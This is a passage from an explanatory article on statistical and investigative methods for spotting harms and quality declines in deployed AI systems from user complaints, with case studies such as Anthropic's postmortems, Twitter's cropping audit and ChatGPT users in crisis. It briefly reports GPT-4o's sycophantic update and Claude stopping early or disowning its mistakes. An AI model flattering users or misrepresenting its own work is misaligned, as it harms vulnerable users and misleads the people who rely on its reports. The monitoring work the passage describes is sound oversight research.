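Copying causes trouble here too, because some of today's complaints prompt others tomorrow. In one of Bourazas's examples, half of each day's deviation from the baseline carries over to the next day. A chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 days then gives one every 38. The standard remedy is to predict each day's count from the preceding days and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about chatbots more generally. Users adapt to earlier replies, and companies change the models and the documents those models use, so an analyst should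 ask whether today's figures are unusual given what came before.

An analyst who doubts the textbook thresholds can set one from past data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes doing this for CUSUM and four other detectors, which track the quality of a model's answers over a long conversation. The method is to take runs in which nothing changed and choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms under a set limit. A complaints team could do the same with months in which nothing unusual happened.

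A company may gain more from sorting its complaints accurately than from refining the rule that triggers an alarm. This is an analogy from *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which deals with how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model produces after it starts making things up and before a detector raises an alarm. One new detector was much faster than a simple one. Most of the improvement came from scoring each token better, and only about a quarter came from adding up evidence over time.

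### Monitoring fairness with CUSUM

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) applies CUSUM to a model's decisions instead of to complaints. It tracks the demographic parity difference, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions across groups. Researchers often treat a gap below 0.1 as acceptable. Narla's monitor adds up any excess over 0.11 and raises an alert once the total passes 0.1. If the gap stays at 0.15, each check adds 0.04, so the alert comes at the third check.

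Narla tried this on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after applying a correction meant to narrow the gap in each. The simulation then gradually widened the gap until it had moved 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two checks, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight checks after the gap began to widen. It never flagged the remaining seven, one of which reached a gap of about 0.13 too late for enough excess to build up.

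Narla chose the size of each slide in advance, so the results do not show how often real models become less fair. They do show an advantage of using a fixed standard, because a monitor that compared each model with its own past would have classed the nine bad ones as normal. However, the company has to know each person's group and the model's decision about them, and it has to agree on a standard. For most complaints about chatbots, nobody has agreed on how many are acceptable.

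### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, however high the threshold. Some newer tests are "anytime-valid", meaning the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 10%, even if the analyst checks the results every day for years.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues used such tests to check whether forum posts about using ChatGPT for therapy had risen more than 5% above their historical level. These posts became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024. Public discussion of GPT-4o's behaviour grew sharply only in April 2025, after the sycophantic update. An analyst can also restart the tests at each release to look for changes since that date.

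The researchers ran the tests in hindsight and chose the topic of therapy already knowing that it mattered. An analyst in 2024 would have had dozens of topics to choose from. The result also depended on how software had sorted the posts. With categories learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, no test gave an alert, probably because those categories fitted later posts about therapy badly.

### Groups that are over-represented among reports

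The total number of complaints can stay level while the system harms one group. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test for this by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed to the system. Their later work on aggregated individual reporting builds on this test.

Let μ⁰ be the group's share of the people exposed, such as all applicants for a loan, and μ its share of the reports. The analyst picks a factor β, and the two hypotheses are

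H₀: μ ≤ βμ⁰  
H₁: μ > βμ⁰

For example, suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank and 2,000 of them belong to a certain group, so the group's share of applicants is μ⁰ = 20%. The bank receives 400 reports of unfair refusal, 140 of them from the group, so the group's share of reports is μ = 35%. The group is over-represented among the reports by a factor of 35 / 20 = 1.75.

This could mean that the bank wrongs members of the group more often, or that they are readier to report. To separate the two explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. It counts mistaken reports as well as genuine ones. The same ratio within the group is ρ_G. The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate in the whole population. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and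 the group is over-represented by at least β, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

In the example, 7% of the group's members filed a report (140 of 2,000), compared with 4% of all applicants (400 of 10,000). Dividing 7 by 4 gives 1.75 again because, by Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. Over-representation is therefore the relative risk multiplied by ρ_G / ρ, the group's reports per harm divided by the average. If ρ_G / ρ is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β / b.

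If the group files at most 25% more reports per harm than average, b is 1.25. Over-representation of 1.75 then implies a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the bank harms members of this group at least 40% more often than applicants in general. The analyst doesn't need to know what share of harms people report, which is rarely known.

Because the reports arrive one at a time, the researchers tried several anytime-valid versions of the test. One works like a series of bets against H₀. Suppose βμ⁰ is 0.35 and the analyst stakes half a unit for each unit of money held. A report from the group multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.325, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.825. If the group's true share of reports is 35%, these gains and losses cancel out on average. The chance of ever multiplying the money tenfold is then at most one in ten,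 so a tenfold gain is evidence against H₀ at the 10% level. With 29 groups to test, the analyst requires a 290-fold gain for any one, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging any group to at most 10%. The actual procedure adjusts the stake after each report.

### How many reports the test needs

The researchers first applied the test to reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, which would have been on 8 May. Raising β to 3 increased the number of reports needed only to 80 and 302.

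These results are encouraging, but they make the method look better than it is, because the disparity was very large and the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. They point out, however, that an analyst in early 2021 might have learned which one to examine from doctors' case studies.

For mortgages, a harder case, the researchers used 2019 US data on applicants to three of the largest lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. This is only a proxy for unfairness, because a lender may have other grounds for refusing such a person. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No real reports existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In one simulation, every refused applicant reported. In the other two, either the financially strongest or the weakest applicants were the most likely to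 report.

The table gives the number of reports before the first alarm. The vaccine figures are for men aged 18 to 29. The mortgage figures are averages over 100 random orderings and assume that every refused applicant reports. Both Z-tests count the group's reports and compare the count with a rising threshold. The asymptotic version is exact only for very large numbers of reports.

| Test | Vaccines, β = 2 | Mortgages, β = 1.2 | Mortgages, β = 1.8 |
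|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Z-test | 34 | 69 | 2,703 |
| Betting test | 61 | 519 | 9,977 |
| Finite-sample Z-test | 69 | 1,546 | 29,751 (24 of 100 runs gave no alarm within 40,000 reports) |

When the disparity is modest, an analyst who sets β high to allow for large differences in reporting may need thousands of reports. The researchers suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports come in, which is statistically valid.

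The tests raised alarms soonest when the reports were least reliable. With β = 1.2, the betting test needed 638 reports to raise an alarm when the strongest applicants reported most, and 403 when the weakest did. The asymptotic test was the fastest in every case, but with β = 1.6 and the weakest applicants reporting most, it flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal. The betting test therefore seems the better choice unless speed matters more than accuracy.

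When two groups are over-represented in the reports by the same factor, the tests tend to flag the larger one first because its reports accumulate faster. A harm that affects 0.5% of users may never produce enough reports to trigger an alarm.

### Disproportionality ratios in drug safety

Similarly, drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug. They can compare reports with other reports instead. In this invented example, they want to know whether drug A causes liver injury.

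| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about drug A and 1% of the reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 3% / 1% = 3. The reporting odds ratio is (30 × 49,500) / (970 × 500) ≈ 3.06. The two ratios are close whenever the side effect is a small share of all reports. A software company could use the same table, with a new model version in the top row and "wrong medical advice" in the first column.

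Publicity that increases every kind of report about a drug equally doesn't change these ratios. If all the counts for drug A double, liver injury is still 3% of them. But the ratios can change for reasons unrelated to the harm. If another 2,000 people report headaches from drug A, the 30 liver injuries become 1% of its reports and the ratio falls to 1, even though the number of liver injuries is the same. For a chatbot, a wave of complaints about a new button could hide a dangerous fault in the same way.

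The over-representation test avoids this problem because the analyst can restrict it to reports of one harm, but the analyst has to know the size of each group and assume a limit on how much reporting differs between them. Vaccine monitoring often compares reports with the historical rate of the same symptom. Dai and colleagues note that such methods generally don't account for how people report. Their own test at least makes its assumption about reporting explicit, so others can dispute it.

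### When the assumptions fail

A bank can count its applicants by age, and US lenders have to publish data on applicants' race and sex. A chatbot's developer often doesn't know its users' age, race or sex, and a small error in a group's share of the population can change the conclusion. If the group in the bank example made up 25% of applicants instead of 20%, the over-representation would be 1.4 and the implied relative risk at least 1.12, which would be little cause for alarm. Even for vaccines, the researchers had no figures for each combination of age and sex. They multiplied the share of vaccinated people in each age band by the share of each sex, which assumes that age and sex are unrelated. Population shares can also change over time, as they did when teenagers became eligible for the vaccine.

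The weakest point is the assumed limit, b, on how much groups differ in reporting. When every refused mortgage applicant in the simulation reported, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per wrongful refusal as the average. This could happen even if its members were no quicker to complain, because groups with more financially weak applicants have more justified refusals, and those were reported too. If b is 2.3, an over-representation of 1.75 implies only that the group's relative risk is at least 0.76, so the group may have been treated better than average. The ratio was 1.5 or lower for 95% of groups, but an analyst who assumes a limit of 1.25 without evidence may still falsely accuse a bank.

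Differences in reporting can also hide harm. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but files half as many reports per harm as average, it will have exactly its expected share of reports, and the test will not flag it however much data is collected.

The basic version of the test also assumes that reports are independent, which a viral post can easily make false. Suppose that the bank's 400 reports include 80 from the group, matching its 20% share. Then a member's angry post spreads among other members, and 100 more of them report. The group now accounts for 180 of 500 reports, or 36%, and is over-represented by a factor of 1.8. Dividing by 1.25 suggests a relative risk of at least 1.44, although the bank's decisions have not changed. The researchers say that their method can be adapted to reports that are not independent, but that would not solve the whole problem, because the post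 has also increased the group's reports per harm, possibly by far more than the 25% the test allows for.

An analyst can rerun the test on reports from before the post, or ask people what prompted them to write. A more reliable check is to verify a random sample of reports from each group, which Dai and colleagues list among the options for aggregated reporting. Suppose officers re-examine 50 reported refusals from the group and 50 from other applicants. If hardly any of the group's refusals were wrongful, the alarm was probably false. If the same share were wrongful in both samples, the group's extra reports still need explaining, because it may have suffered more wrongful refusals or simply reported more of them.

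The assumptions hold best when people are grouped by something other than their personal characteristics. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find a badly made batch. A software company could similarly group users by the model version or the machine that handled their requests. The company can see from its logs what share of requests each machine handled, and users rarely know which machine they got, so they have no reason to report one more readily than another. If the company assigns requests to machines at random, and one machine handles 5% of requests but accounts for 20% of complaints, there is probably something wrong with that machine.

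## Tracing complaints to their cause

A statistical alarm indicates that complaints have risen, but engineers still have to find out why. They usually group the reports by symptom, then split them by version, platform, feature and date, and compare the dates with a log of recent changes. Next, they try to reproduce the problem on the build that users have, and remove the suspected changes one at a time until the fault goes away.

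OpenAI's Codex team followed roughly this procedure in October 2025. Reports of odd, specific behaviour were the easiest to trace, whereas the cause of a complaint that Codex had got worse could have been in any part of the system. For example, some users had seen the assistant switch languages in the middle of an answer. According to Tibo, the team traced this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

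To split the data, the team trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep coming back, based on details such as software version, operating system, hardware and subscription plan. These models and separate tests on each type of hardware suggested that some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team retired them.

A change can coincide with complaints without causing them. The team compared what its software had sent to the model over several months and found two extra newline characters around a list of tools. After further analysis, the engineers concluded that these made no difference.

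OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, so they would run into the same faults. Its engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off. Sixty switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so nobody could have tested them all. After a week the team had found several small faults but no large one.

Removing changes one at a time works best when only one of them is at fault. If two changes each cause the same symptom, an engineer who removes just one will still receive complaints, and may wrongly conclude that the one they removed was harmless.

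### Three faults at once

In August 2025, Anthropic's systems had three faults at once, which the company described the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic offers Claude in several sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and runs it on several kinds of chip.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while the fault lasted.

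The fault affected so many users because each sends many messages. Even if only 0.8% of messages are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, assuming each is routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted one another.

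The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused Claude to produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question.

The third fault arose when new code for choosing tokens exposed an old bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug came and went depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

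| Fault | Began | Models affected | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, complete on its own platforms by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3), and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

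Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Engineers knew that complaints had jumped on 29 August but did not at first connect the jump with a routing change made that day, which seemed too ordinary to matter.

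Anthropic also releases changes to small groups of users first, but it does not explain why this failed to expose the faults. One likely reason is that the routing error affected too few requests to stand out in a small group. Another is that the change of 29 August, which made an existing fault worse, was unrelated to any new model, so nobody had reason to watch the quality of answers.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often had complaints without the bad answers that prompted them. These limits protect users, and faster debugging would not justify dropping them. Engineers can do some of the work without reading conversations. If a complaint includes a request number, they can look up which server handled the request, and software can search for stray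 Thai characters without showing anyone the conversation.

Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, and promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### Why averages hide such faults

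Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and a fault raises that rate to 30% for 0.8% of requests. The overall rate rises by only 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, to 10.16%.

To tell two failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a company has to grade about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests from each version. This assumes that it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 10% and 10.16%, n is roughly 560,000.

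| Comparison | Failure rates | Graded requests needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after a fault that affects 0.8% of requests | 10% and 10.16% | 560,000 |
| All traffic before and after a fault that affects 16% of requests | 10% and 13.2% | 1,600 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 10% and 30% | 60 |

Comparing the two kinds of server reduces the work almost ten-thousandfold. Engineers don't know beforehand which split will reveal the fault, so they may have to try many. If they try 50 and lower the accepted chance of a false alarm to 0.1% for each, they still need only about 130 requests from each group, up from 60.

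The same arithmetic limits what a staged rollout can catch. If the first small group sends 10,000 requests, the fault affects 80 of them and causes about 16 extra bad answers. The company would expect about 1,000 bad answers anyway, give or take 30, so the release would look normal. (The failure rates here are invented, because Anthropic did not publish how often misrouted requests went wrong.)

A company can also get more from each test by giving both versions the same questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) point out that only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. Suppose that, of 10,000 questions, 550 are answered correctly only by the old version and 450 only by the new one, so accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. If the versions were equally good, a gap this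 large in the old one's favour would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. But an analyst who treated the two scores as independent, with accuracy near 50%, would find a drop of only 1.4 standard errors and probably dismiss it. With this method, the researchers could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to a real decline.

Pairing does not help if the fault never affects the test questions. Questions sent straight to a correctly configured server would never have been misrouted, so Anthropic's decision to run evaluations on its live systems probably mattered more than making the evaluations more sensitive.

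### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The reported problems again had three causes, this time in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been much faster for most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. The software was working as intended, so a search for bugs would not have found the cause.

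On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. As a result, Claude lost its record of why it had chosen to do things. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes this had the same cause, because each deletion also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. Engineers who grouped reports only by symptom would have separated the two complaints.

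Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Its engineers had needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hindered the search. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case, but some customers normally worked in such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

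The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's standing instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it in a different prompt might have shown no effect.

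Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the standing instructions, and continue removing individual lines to test their effect. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent would get a longer trial and a gradual release. The company also reset subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. When Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not, so the company planned to let the reviewer see more of the surrounding code. These measures address the causes that Anthropic found, but tests will still miss a bug that appears only after an hour of idleness unless they include that wait.

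### What users measured for themselves

Before the second postmortem, users tried to find the cause themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them exchanging prompts, benchmarks and side-by-side outputs. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power, which the company denied.

The most detailed evidence was an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, names her as the apparent source. The original text seems to be benvanik's (2026) post, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. According to the post, Claude wrote the analysis from the poster's logs.

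Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the first two weeks, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user interrupted Claude about six times as often.

InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit badly. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. An earlier change fits the dates better. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, mentioned on Hacker News (as bcherny) that from 9 February the new Opus 4.6 set its own thinking time.

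The user's habits had changed as well. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, but in March he ran five to ten or more and worked on more projects. Most of the January logs were lost, and the audit's percentages imply that its "good" period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. A script that caught Claude stopping early or disowning its mistakes fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote the script in response to such incidents, so it may not have been running earlier.

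The audit is therefore good evidence that Claude behaved differently in this person's work, but weak evidence about why. It attributed the change to a reduction in thinking and noted that Anthropic had begun to hide Claude's reasoning at about the time quality fell. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. An outsider can't settle such a question, because only Anthropic can revert its server settings one at a time.

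In early April, Cherny attributed the reported drop in thinking to the February change and the lower effort setting. His explanation left out the memory bug, which had been running since 26 March. When a user still had trouble at high effort, he asked for a report to see whether it was "within variance". Some users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response. They had noticed a real problem, although many misidentified its cause.

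### Complaints when the model has not changed

Users can also be wrong about a decline. In 2023, many were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse, and a comparison of its March and June versions by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm it. One of their tests asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so the two were about equally bad at the task. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which can easily break a prompt that used to work, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost any ability.

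The clearest evidence that people can mistakenly believe a model has got worse comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). They analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. They kept only votes on models with fixed versions, which left 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

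For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters still preferred the same answers but were less willing to call them good enough. A change in who voted can't explain all of the rise, because it also appeared among individual voters over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

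Harder questions could produce the same pattern. Controlling for the language, subject, difficulty and length of prompts reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month, although the data did not include the prompts themselves. The votes also can't show whether people expected more or had become better at spotting mistakes. Arena's visitors like comparing models, so ordinary users' standards may rise more slowly.

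Some users expect a decline before they have seen one. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, quotes someone who greeted Opus 4.1 by advising others to save screenshots as proof for "when they quietly make it worse in a few weeks". A real fault did follow, and the share of posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points.

A company can distinguish rising standards from a real decline by keeping old answers and having people grade them again alongside new ones. Suppose that in March graders reject 15% of a chatbot's answers to 2,000 questions. In September, the chatbot answers the same questions again, and new graders judge both sets without knowing which is which. If they reject 20% of each set, standards have risen and the chatbot has not declined. If they reject 20% of the old answers and 26% of the new ones, higher standards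 account for five points of the rise and the chatbot's decline accounts for the other six.

Chen and his co-authors suggest a cheaper check, which is to keep some unchanged models in use and see whether people become harsher about those too. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 seemed to be getting worse. Subtracting the trend in votes on other models reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. But if a company runs its old and new models on the same servers, a server fault would damage both, and the company could mistake it for rising standards. Saved answers avoid this problem because their text cannot change.

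Saved questions can also go out of date. Codex was replacing users' longer conversations with summaries more often, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that accuracy fell each time it did so. These users could get worse results even if the model hadn't changed, and a test using last year's short questions would not show the decline. The company therefore has to add recent questions to its tests and grade them separately from the old ones.

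## Using press reports, social media and incident databases

People who have a bad experience with a model often post about it publicly instead of telling the company. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe how such a post can turn into an investigation. Someone notices harmful behaviour, usually by accident, and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them on the system. If enough people join in, journalists write about it, and the company may respond. Many of these investigations stop before the company does anything.

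Users can find faults that professional testers miss, because users know things the testers do not. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image captioner. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

### Google Photos, 2015

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, which Google had released the month before. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that Google had begun to sort users' pictures by what was in them. It had correctly labelled his brother's graduation, but had put photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter.

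A senior Google engineer replied about two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Alciné told Mashable that the label was gone from his app within 15 hours. Google could act this quickly partly because the screenshot clearly showed the error and the engineer knew whose account to examine. Anthropic's engineers had neither advantage when users complained in 2025 that Claude had got worse.

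Repairing the classifier took much longer. According to a 2015 press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, Google's first fix did not work. Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In 2023, reporters tested the app with 44 images for the New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*. The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

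Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few employees to try it before release. Blocking a label corrects neither problem, and outsiders cannot tell whether the underlying classifier has improved. Some years later, Google caught a similar error in time, when internal tests showed that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals.

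### Twitter's image cropping, 2020

Twitter (now X) used a model to crop photos for post previews. The model predicted where people would look first and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, a researcher called Colin Madland posted a picture of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides of the picture and reposted it, and the preview still showed only him.

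Other users then ran their own experiments. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the model might be responding to McConnell's red tie, but swapping the ties gave the same result. According to Shen and colleagues, others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

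These were sensible experiments, but they could not show how often the model favoured white people. The model always crops the same photo in the same way, so a thousand copies of the McConnell picture count as one observation. People are also more likely to post a striking result than a dull one. Suppose that 1,000 users each try a different pair of faces, and those who get the white face are four times as likely to post the result. If the model favours neither group, 80% of the posts will show a white face. If it picks the white face 54% of the time, 82% will, which is too small a difference to notice by reading the posts.

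Twitter at first answered that it had tested the model for bias before using it. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company said it had put two faces side by side 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, and found no bias. It admitted it should have published the method so outsiders could check it.

A test of 200 pairs is too small to detect a modest bias. Even if the model has no preference, chance will often move the result up to seven percentage points from 50%, so a model that picks the white face 54% of the time would pass about four times in five. One user ran an independent test with only 92 pairs, which widens that margin to about ten points.

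Twitter's researchers later ran a much larger test, which Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) describe in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database, for each comparison between two groups, such as white women and Black men. The margin of error was about one percentage point. The table restates the main results from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which reported them as differences from 50%.

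| Comparison | Group favoured | How often the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The users were right that the model favoured white faces, but the preference was much weaker than the famous examples suggested and depended on the rest of the picture. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the model slightly favoured Black men over white men. The user who tested 92 pairs had placed the faces on a white background, and the model also favoured Black people in his test. The researchers suggest that light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in their photos, though they call this speculative.

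In March 2021, Twitter began testing a version of its phone apps that showed ordinary photos in full, and by May it had released the change to everyone. The company argued that people should decide how to present themselves, and that automatic cropping would take away that choice even if it treated every group equally. In October 2020, before it had the results of the larger test, Twitter had already promised to rely less on automatic cropping, so the public reports seem to have influenced the decision more than the measured size of the bias did.

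### Why some reports spread and others don't

A user had complained about the same model in January 2019, after Twitter cropped a news site's picture of two women and two men, cutting off both women's heads but neither man's. Few people joined in, and Twitter made no change, although the people who started this audit and the 2020 one had similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, but they leave the question open.

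Twitter's researchers later also checked the complaint that the cropping model focused on women's bodies, using 100 celebrity photos of each sex. About three crops in 100 missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt, and the rate was similar for men and women. This is some evidence against a general tendency of this kind, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a small difference, and celebrity photos may differ from what most people post.

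Two disputes about online ratings show how little publicity can depend on the strength of the evidence. Owners of small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They discussed it on Yelp's own forums, and the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits and a great deal of press coverage. The lawsuits failed, and nobody proved the accusation. On the travel site Booking.com, guests found that a hotel scored 2.5 out of 10 even if they gave it the lowest mark for everything. Anyone could confirm this, but it attracted little attention. Shen and colleagues point out that the Yelp users had their livelihoods at stake and a place to talk to each other, while the hotel guests could only mention the problem in their reviews. (Booking.com did later lower the minimum score to 1.)

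Shen and colleagues' own collection of 15 cases has the same bias, because they started with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more. It is good evidence of how users' audits work, but not of how often they succeed.

### Harms the company was not looking for

Journalists can also find harms that a company has not thought to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article in The New York Times. In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and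 child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

By November, the newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters can ask families what happened after a conversation ended, whereas a developer who reads only the transcript may never learn that the user went to hospital.

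These cases gave OpenAI good reason to investigate, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. The reporters had no way to find every case, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. We can't estimate how many cases reporters miss by comparing the two counts, because the newspaper counted known crises and OpenAI counted possible signs of illness.

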